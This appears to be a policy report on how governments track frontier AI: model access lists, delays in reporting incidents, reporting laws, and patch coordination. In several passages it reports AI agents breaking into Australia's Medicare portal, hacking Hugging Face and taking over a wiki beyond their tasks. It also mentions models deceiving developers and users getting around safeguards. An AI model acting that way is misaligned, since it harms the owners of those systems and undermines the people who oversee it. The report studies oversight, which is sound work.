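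The two sides also disagree about whether the White House threatened Anthropic over SK Telecom. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls after learning of the foreign recipient, a couple of weeks before it imposed them. The person close to Anthropic told the Post that the first threat came on 12 June, the day of the order, after Amazon warned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Wired, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom immediately and that nobody had threatened export controls at that stage. This supports Anthropic's account, unless Wired relied on the same people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the safeguards and the export controls, though officials could have raised it earlier, in a separate conversation about the list.

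Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, because the officials were defending an order that many security experts had criticised and Anthropic was trying to get it lifted. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also cautioned that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is the executive chairman of Amazon, which the Post had itself disclosed. Still, everyone agrees that a Korean carrier had access and then lost it, and nobody quoted in these reports disputes the figures of 111 and 50.

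### How many names officials lacked

If the 50 organisations came on top of the 111, as the Post's wording suggests, then 161 either had Mythos or were about to get it, and officials had not approved 50 of them, or about 31 per cent. "Roughly 50" could mean 45 or 55, which would make the share 29 or 33 per cent.

The accounts are less clear about the order of events. The Post reported that the 50 had "already received access" when Anthropic disclosed them, which could mean they joined before or after officials approved the 111. Asia Business Daily says Anthropic added the 50 after submitting the list. Gyu (2026), in *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model*, also describes an expansion beyond what the government had approved. Gizmodo says Anthropic was still planning to add the 111 when the 50 already had access, so by its account the 50 may have come first.

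The total would be the same either way, but Anthropic's mistake would be different. If the 50 joined after officials approved the list, the list was complete at the time, and Anthropic should have reported the additions sooner. If they joined before, the list was already missing current users when officials approved it. About 100 organisations, including the April partners, would have had Mythos that day, and officials would have been checking 111 that were still waiting without knowing about half of those already using it.

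The 50 were probably not just the April partners, although the number is the same. If they were, the episode would look much less serious, because Anthropic had already announced that group. But SK Telecom was reportedly one of the late names, and it is very unlikely to have been an April partner. On 2 June The Herald Business reported that the carrier had only recently decided to seek membership, after stepping back from an earlier attempt. This also makes it more likely that SK Telecom, at least, joined after Anthropic submitted the list, which it probably did in May.

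| Reading | Total organisations | Names officials lacked | Compared with the announced 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 joined after approval; April partners separate | 50 + 111 + 50 = 211 | 50 of 161 later recipients (31 per cent) | 11 more |
| The 50 joined before approval; April partners separate | 50 + 50 + 111 = 211 | 50 of about 100 then using Mythos (50 per cent) | 11 more |
| The 50 were the April partners | 50 + 111 = 161 | At most about 40, since eleven names were public | 39 fewer |

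The total would also be 161 if the list of 111 already included the April partners. Neither 211 nor 161 matches the 200 that news reports gave in June, partly because that figure is the sum of two rounded numbers, 50 and 150. The 111, the 50 and the 150 also count different things. Officials had approved the 111, the 50 had access, and the 150 were organisations that Anthropic had announced. Bloomberg Government described the 200 as groups with access, but on 2 June some of them may not yet have met the security requirements for logging in.

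Rounding and a few dropouts could explain a difference of 11 but not easily one of 39, which is another reason to think that the April partners were separate from both the 111 and the 50. In that case the 161 were probably mostly the same organisations as the "approximately 150" in the announcement. Anyone at the White House who compared that announcement with the approved list would have seen that about 40 names were missing.

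The accounts also differ on which model was involved. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* says Anthropic planned to give the organisations Mythos 5. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) says both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미국, 앤트로픽 ‘미토스’ 수출 통제…‘중국 연계 의혹’ 한국 통신사 때문* refers to a new version of Mythos. The confusion may come from the Post, which called the model Anthropic's newest. That would have been Mythos 5 when the Post published its report, but the newest publicly known version when Anthropic submitted the list was Mythos Preview.

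SK Telecom almost certainly had Mythos Preview. *SKT, 앤트로픽 ‘클로드 미토스’ 접근권 확보...앤트로픽 ‘글래스윙’ 참여* (전, 2026), a report on the Korean site Insight, named that model when the carrier announced its membership, and SC Media named it for the whole June expansion. For the 111, it is unclear which model was involved. If Anthropic was seeking approval for Mythos 5, some April partners may have been on the list as existing customers due for the newer model, and adding the groups together would count them twice. The model also affects what officials had agreed to, since they might accept a customer for one model and refuse it a stronger one.

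### Users who are not on the list

Even if Anthropic had supplied every name on time, the list would not have included the unauthorised group that was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April. To learn who is using the model, a developer has to check its logs. Comparing them with the access list can reveal active accounts that match no approved customer. The comparison won't catch an intruder who uses an approved customer's login, because the activity appears under that customer's name.

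Conversely, some approved organisations have not started using the model. The Herald Business reported on 4 June, two days after Anthropic's announcement, that SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency already had access. Other new members may have taken longer to meet the security requirements. A government would overestimate how many hospitals are using Mythos to look for flaws if it counted every hospital on the list.

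Officials also learn little about what a customer is doing from its name on the list. 전 noted that SK Telecom had not disclosed which of its systems it would test first, whether the tests would use customer data, or whether they would take place in an isolated environment. An official judging the danger of a mistaken approval would want to know this, because a carrier that runs the model on its live network could discover weaknesses in equipment that other carriers also use.

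Checking names by hand will also become impractical as these programmes grow. White House officials could read through 111 names, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told SC Media that adding partners would make access harder to control and the damage wider if the controls failed. With lists that long, officials would have to check most customers against general rules and keep individual review for the riskiest kinds of access.

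### OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Officials already had the partners' details, according to LB.ua. Anthropic had given officials only 111 names in advance, and they reportedly waited days for the other 50, who already had access.

OpenAI had an easier job because its group was small. It had also just seen what could happen to a company that officials thought had handled its list badly. LB.ua does not specify what the "details" were. If OpenAI gave only the names of organisations, officials would still have had to look into owners and affiliates themselves, as they did with SK Telecom. It is also unclear whether officials could remove a partner from the list. The episode is therefore better evidence that a developer can share a short list promptly than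 that the government knew who would be using the model.

The government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 the same day, but only for American organisations. That avoided another dispute over a foreign carrier, but an American company can still have foreign owners, contractors and staff. DW reported that the administration had not said how it would vet the organisations or on what grounds it would give them access. Without knowing those grounds, a developer can't tell which owners or affiliates would disqualify a customer until officials object.

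## Finding out when something has gone wrong

An official may know how capable a model is and which organisations can use it, and still not hear when it breaks into somebody's system. Before a government can respond, the developer has to detect the break-in and report it, and whoever receives the report has to act on it. Each step adds delay, and a legal reporting deadline usually shortens only the time between detection and reporting.

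### How 83 days passed in Australia

The best-documented case of 2026 involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set an agent, a model that takes actions on its own to complete a task, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

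The first interval was therefore at most 54 days, the second at least 29, and the third between five and six. The government received notice 83 days after the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the American date of the breach, 18 June. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days because it mixes time zones.

Detection took longest, apparently because OpenAI was not watching such runs closely as they happened. It found the breach only after a separate incident in July led it to go back through old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review around 50 petabytes of data. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that the company expected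 the review to take months. A victim can also shorten the delay by noticing the intrusion itself, but Services Australia hadn't. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

Kwon gave two reasons for the second interval. The company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Its staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts rather than ministers, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. OpenAI had a much better channel. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had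 known of the breach for about three weeks, though it is unclear whether Altman knew.

OpenAI was also partly responsible for the third interval. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. This may be the channel described in Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, which tells people not to use it to report cyber-attacks and directs them to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The directorate heard about the breach on 15 September, from inside the government.

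But the agency was slow too. Its staff began checking the report on Friday 11 September, confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday and rated the incident as low in impact. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. It took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of the 165 breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

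These delays mattered even though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI's security team wrote up the breach, so anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. HeadTopics reported that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours.

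### Who told officials in other cases

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI, iTnews reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In a campaign letter, Not For Private Gain (2026) also wrote that OpenAI found out after Hugging Face had gone public and contacted law enforcement.

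A rule requiring developers to report within 24 hours of detection would not have changed that order of events. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* says OpenAI reported the incident publicly on 21 July, a day after it identified its agents. The problem was that OpenAI took at least a week to identify them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, so there was evidence of the intrusion on OpenAI's machines as well as the victim's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's main cyber agency, published a notice about the incident on 24 July, so it was already following the behaviour of OpenAI's agents seven weeks before anyone told it about Medicare.

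On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach was between 91 and 120 days old by then. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. If Anthropic found the earlier breaches through that review, most of the delay came before detection, as it did with Medicare. Google did not confirm an event from May until September, after a press report.

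| Case | Event | Developer knew | Route by which the news first got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The victim told law enforcement and went public on 16 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
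| Google | May | By September | The press reported it, and Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI agent, New South Wales government | Shortly before 6 October | Within 48 hours | OpenAI told the state government |

The table shows how the news first became known, but a company may have told an official privately before announcing anything. Even so, officials who relied on developers alone would have missed the start of the Hugging Face case. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). A press report in April made the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview public.

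### The October hearing and its results

Kwon apologised to the Australian parliament's committee on AI on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties before it fully understood what had happened. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this monitoring was why OpenAI had notified New South Wales quickly. This is one case and relies on OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that the company can cut the delay from months to days when it is watching for a problem.

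Nine days later, the promise sounded more cautious when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the company contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* noted that he did not commit to a timeline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. The two statements are compatible, since a company can be sure that something happened without knowing the details. But if a company decides for itself how confident it must be, it can take weeks to reach that point.

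In September, OpenAI had set itself deadlines for telling the public, rather than governments, about incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on the day the company disclosed six other incidents, it also introduced a process for employees to report suspected cases. OpenAI would take up to six business days to publish cases that were ready and up to 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, could take longer. The Medicare incident involved a third party, because it was a break-in at a government website, so it could easily have had no deadline.

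OpenAI's backlog shows why it wanted a new process. The company discovered several of the six incidents on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It published them 114 days later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that one incident took place in October 2025, and that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

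Publishing quickly can cause problems for the affected agency. When a minister's staff read about OpenAI's deadlines on 18 September, they worried that the company might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish until both sides agreed. This is a fair request from an agency that is still checking its logs, and it is easier to grant if the rules set an earlier deadline for telling the agency than for telling the public.

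Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Orr said Anthropic would already notify Australian authorities within days if it detected its models misbehaving. But both companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, as reported in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

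On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), however, the recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (a model doing what its users or developers did not intend) and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government has not published the review's findings.

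Australia plans legislation in 2027 for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. How many hours or days "rapidly" means is still undecided. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened a criminal investigation into the June breach because it had not received a formal report of a crime.

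### What four laws would have required

California, New York, the European Union and the United States each have an incident-reporting law that might seem to cover a case like the Medicare one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 makes the organisation that suffers an incident responsible for reporting it.

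| Law | Main triggers | Deadline and recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, to the state Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
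| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's, after amendment | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach; to the EU's AI Office | Duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
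| US, infrastructure incident reporting | A substantial cyber incident at a covered operator | 72 hours after the operator reasonably believes it occurred, to CISA | Depends on a final rule, which CISA had put off until May 2026 |

California's law would not have required notice of the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent went around an outside agency's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to an emergency office in California by 27 August. Nothing in the law would have required OpenAI or that office to tell Australia.

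New York's deadline is much shorter and would have expired on 15 August, three days after OpenAI documented the breach. But the law was not yet in force, and its triggers would have excluded the case for the same reasons.

The EU's code comes closest, because it names cyberattacks among the serious breaches that developers must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. For the Medicare incident, the deadline would have been 17 August. But Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not serious. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this agent ran on an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found a similar gap for the posts on the German wiki. OpenAI had signed the code, but the code's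 deadlines did not cover that kind of event. Even if the code had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have reported it to Brussels, not to the Australian government.

The American infrastructure rule would have helped least. It does not cover Services Australia, and even a comparable American operator would have had 72 hours to report after it reasonably believed that a substantial incident had occurred. It would have had no reason to believe that until OpenAI's email arrived. The rule could matter more in a case like Hugging Face, where the victim noticed first. The deadline binds no operator until CISA's final rule takes effect, so anyone planning to rely on it would need to check whether that has happened.

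None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell any government about the breach, and none would have required it to tell the government whose system its agent had entered. California's and New York's reporting requirements mostly cover physical or very large harm, while the Australian government wanted to know about unauthorised access that had so far done little damage. The Australian recommendation on misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents is broad enough to cover such a case, if parliament enacts it.

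### Short deadlines and unreliable reports

A developer that has just found a suspicious log may not know whose system its agent entered, whether the agent got anything, or whether it was an intrusion at all. A deadline of a day or two would force it to guess, and officials might take a system offline or alarm the public because of a mistake. Companies that feared penalties might also report everything, leaving agencies to find the serious cases. Lehane said that governments disagree about when they should be told, with some wanting a deep analysis first and others wanting to know at once.

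The Australian case gives this argument some support. Services Australia, with help from penetration testers, took until 15 September to confirm a single report that OpenAI had already investigated. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. If it had sent each of them an unchecked suspicion, many would have spent days investigating, some for nothing. The known extent of the incident also changed over time. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian count of four Australian government systems in the June incident, but by October OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites, so a report that claimed to be complete in August would probably have been wrong.

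Staged reporting largely meets this objection, because the first report doesn't have to be complete. Under the EU's code, a developer sends an initial report within the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American infrastructure law also requires operators to supplement their first report when they learn substantial new information. Officials can treat the first report as a warning and wait for the later ones before assigning blame or drawing wider lessons.

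The Medicare email shows how little a first report needs to include. The most useful fact in it was that someone could make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. Services Australia needed that fact to start checking the portal, but OpenAI's assurance that there was no evidence of access to patient records could have followed later. OpenAI has not said exactly when it understood the flaw, but it seems unlikely to have needed all 29 days.

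Staged reporting still needs a rule for when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, as in New York, the company can put off the determination. Starting it at reasonable suspicion leaves less room for delay but produces more false alarms. Companies may also fear that an early, mistaken statement will be used against them. The Australian review proposed protections that address this fear, and compared them with existing rules that limit how agencies can use cyber-incident information that organisations volunteer.

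If OpenAI had sent a first report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If the agency had then acted as quickly as it later did, it could have taken the portal offline by about 21 August. The 54 days before 12 August would have been the same, because OpenAI didn't yet have anything to report. To shorten that interval, a government would need developers to monitor their agents as they run, as OpenAI said it was doing by the time of the New South Wales incident.

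## Getting models and vulnerability findings to infrastructure defenders

Unlike an incident report, a vulnerability report can reach officials early enough to prevent an attack, but only if somebody writes a patch and the operators of the affected equipment install it. In 2026 AI models found flaws much faster than people could fix them. CISA, which normally coordinates this work in the United States, went without Anthropic's Mythos Preview for two months, and the White House then put the Treasury in charge of a new body for coordinating patches.

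### From discovery to an installed patch

wolfSSL is an open-source library that devices use to encrypt their connections and check that the server at the other end is genuine. Billions of devices contain it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify servers, so that a fake bank website, for example, would look real. The library already had a patch when Anthropic described the flaw on 22 May.

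A flaw like this goes through six steps before a device is safe, and different people usually handle different steps. A public coordinator such as CISA doesn't have to do any of these steps itself, but it needs to know which step each serious flaw has reached.

| Step | What the coordinator needs to know | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Who is scanning which software, and with which model | Several teams scan the same code while nobody scans a common pump controller |
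| Validation | Whether a person has reproduced the flaw, and who rated its severity | Operators spend scarce time on false alarms and minor bugs |
| Notice | Whether the maintainer has received the report and replied | A report sits unread and nobody looks for another contact |
| Patch | When a fix is due, and what operators can do until then | Operators have no protection if an attacker finds the flaw first |
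| Distribution | Which products contain the flawed code | Operators don't realise that the patch applies to them |
| Installation | Who has installed the patch, and who can't | Officials count a flaw as fixed while plants are still exposed |

Finding vulnerabilities is now the easy part of getting them fixed. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its open-source findings listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

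A real flaw may still be a minor one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own records. A coordinator that relied on the model's ratings would have operators prioritise many flaws that the maintainers consider less urgent.

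Next, Anthropic or one of its contractors reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. By November maintainers had received 5,087 reports and responded to 3,635. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but reported only 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other reports directly, without the same outside check. Some of the unreported flaws duplicated known bugs, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. Maintainers are short of time too, and some asked the company in May to slow down. Meanwhile, other people are finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that already had patches when Anthropic reported them.

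After wolfSSL's maintainers release a patch, a manufacturer that built the library into a device still has to include the new version in its own update. Customers may not know they need the update, because few companies document the open-source code in their products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. In 2021, CISA and private companies took months to find and fix the systems affected by a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool.

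Operators can search for a flaw by its CVE number, an identifier in a public database, but some maintainers release fixes without publishing an advisory. Operators may then mistake an urgent security update for a routine one. AI tools are also flooding the database with new flaws and reducing the quality of its data, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*.

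Operators are especially slow to install patches on operational technology. They can't easily take it offline, and much of it is old and under the manufacturer's control, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. They can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). A water company that can't install a patch until its next planned shutdown needs other protection in the meantime, such as disconnecting the device from the internet. A coordinator can suggest this only if it knows that the company has the device and can't patch it.

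### How many flaws had patches

Anthropic did not say how many of the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its May update had patches. Its dashboard doesn't show this because it covers only the company's own scans of open-source software. In its June announcement, Anthropic credited the 10,000 findings to its partners, who used the model mainly on their own code.

The open-source figures are the best public evidence of how quickly patches follow reports. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports to maintainers and 97 patches, according to a mailing-list post made at the time on Openwall (2026). By 2 November it showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports will be false alarms that need no patch. Anthropic had also removed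 duplicates from the November total, so the figures for the two dates are only roughly comparable.

The partners have probably patched a larger share, because a company can fix its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. But each partner knows only its own total, so an official who wants to know how many of the 10,000 remain unpatched would have to ask the partners as well as Anthropic.

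Even the number of patches is uncertain. When Garrity checked Anthropic's records around the end of August, the dashboard listed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 flaws as fixed. Anthropic withholds some details until a set period after it reports a flaw, which may explain part of the gap. None of these figures measures how many systems have installed the patches, and Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed.

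### CISA's access to Mythos

CISA attended a briefing on Mythos Preview in April but did not receive the model, two sources told Axios. The NSA was already using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The nominee for the permanent job had been waiting on the Senate for more than a year, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. It is unclear whether these problems slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

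Other civilian agencies had similar trouble. Chief information officers, who run the departments' computer systems, complained that the Office of the National Cyber Director had not told them how to get or use Mythos, according to five unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. "Nobody briefed us," one said. Another described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. The company had held its own briefings for the officers in early May.

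CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the launch, according to two people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. One of them, a US official, said the Office of the National Cyber Director had still not set clear terms for using the model.

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos, so it shares responsibility for CISA not being among them in April. But the government had made it harder for a civilian agency to accept the model. After Anthropic refused to ease restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and the White House ordered agencies to stop using its products. A judge suspended both measures in late March and the NSA used Mythos anyway, so the measures did not make access impossible, but they gave a weakened CISA a good reason to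 hesitate.

The government itself was responsible for the staff cuts, the missing briefings and the reported prohibition. Anthropic's choice of partners can explain at most the two months before CISA had the model, but not why CISA then had no instructions. This judgment is based largely on anonymous officials with grievances, and the Office of the National Cyber Director did not respond to requests for comment. One of the five people said the complaints varied between agencies and that the office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. Kirsten Davies replaced Sean Cairncross as national cyber director in November, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

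Access to Mythos alone would not have been enough, because an agency still has to check the vulnerabilities the model finds and decide which to fix. In its work with utilities and hospitals, CISA may benefit more from other organisations' findings than from its own access to the model, since it doesn't write the software those operators run.

### Suppliers of operational technology

Anthropic's first group consisted mostly of large technology and finance companies. In May, Nextgov/FCW cited four anonymous sources who said that suppliers of operational technology had complained in meetings about being left out. One source said that these suppliers' needs had not been ignored entirely, but that the people choosing the first members "weren't thinking in those terms".

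The suppliers had a good case. Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several American infrastructure sectors by attacking equipment made by Rockwell Automation. A utility often can't repair such equipment itself, so a manufacturer that finds and fixes a flaw can help all its customers at once. But Anthropic's choice is also defensible, because utilities run ordinary operating systems and browsers too, and an attacker may have to get through the office network before reaching the control systems. The mistake was to leave the makers of industrial equipment for a later stage, because they need longer to get their patches installed.

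Anthropic's June expansion added organisations from power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors that the company acknowledged had not been well represented. Many of the new partners maintained software that other organisations relied on. The company did not say how many of them made industrial control equipment.

The government may have been responsible for part of the delay. In the spring, the White House opposed access for about 70 organisations, and nobody has said publicly whether they included suppliers of operational technology. If they did, officials were withholding a tool from companies that the government's infrastructure agencies needed to protect.

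A small utility might not benefit even then. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies also have to work out where to start. A utility with few engineers needs a short list of urgent repairs and help making them, so it would gain little from a model that gave it more vulnerabilities to fix.

### Gold Eagle

The administration announced Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to handle the flood of vulnerability reports. This clearinghouse collects reports from many sources, removes duplicates, sets priorities and coordinates patches. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set it up within 30 days of 2 June, working with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order doesn't require anyone to report a flaw.

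The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and CISA and the Department of War help run it. One reason for the Treasury's role is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos. The clearinghouse's members are mostly unknown. The White House (2026) mentioned open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies without naming them. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the administration did not identify the AI companies involved, though Anthropic said it would take part. An official told reporters that the government would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

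A company that uses an AI model to find a software flaw can report it to Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it, then decides how urgent it is. It passes selected reports to VINCE, a platform where the people who found a flaw can work with the companies that need to fix it. VINCE is run by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The platform has been in use since 2020, according to K&L Gates, although CyberScoop described it as new. Gold Eagle is also meant to send validated findings to software vendors, operators and federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

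The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities, but it gave no count of reports, patches or warnings. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the government should record a baseline at the start so people could tell whether the programme had helped. Useful measures would include the time from report to patch and, for a sample of utilities, the time from patch to installation.

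Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about whether the clearinghouse should exist. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, said the private sector was doing the job well and that the government should instead restaff CISA, which Congress had tasked with raising awareness of vulnerabilities. Several industry projects were already coordinating repairs, including one from IBM and Red Hat, one from the Linux Foundation, and Athena, which the security company Chainguard started. But Athena concentrates on open-source software, so it can do little for a utility whose problem is in a manufacturer's closed code. The government also knows more than these projects about which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do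 about it.

Stamos has a stronger case on who should run it. Moussouris said that researchers and software companies trusted CISA and the CERT Coordination Center after decades of working with them, and that the Treasury had no such relationships. But rebuilding CISA would take time, and an administration that had cut the agency was unlikely to start by restoring it.

Capacity is a more immediate problem. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing resources, but Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. AI can sort the reports faster, but if analysts still have to handle each serious case, the backlog will move from the developers to the center. Lorenc expected most people to keep going to the software's maintainers first and to bring in a national body only when a flaw needed wider coordination.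 The clearinghouse could make better use of its analysts by concentrating on those flaws.

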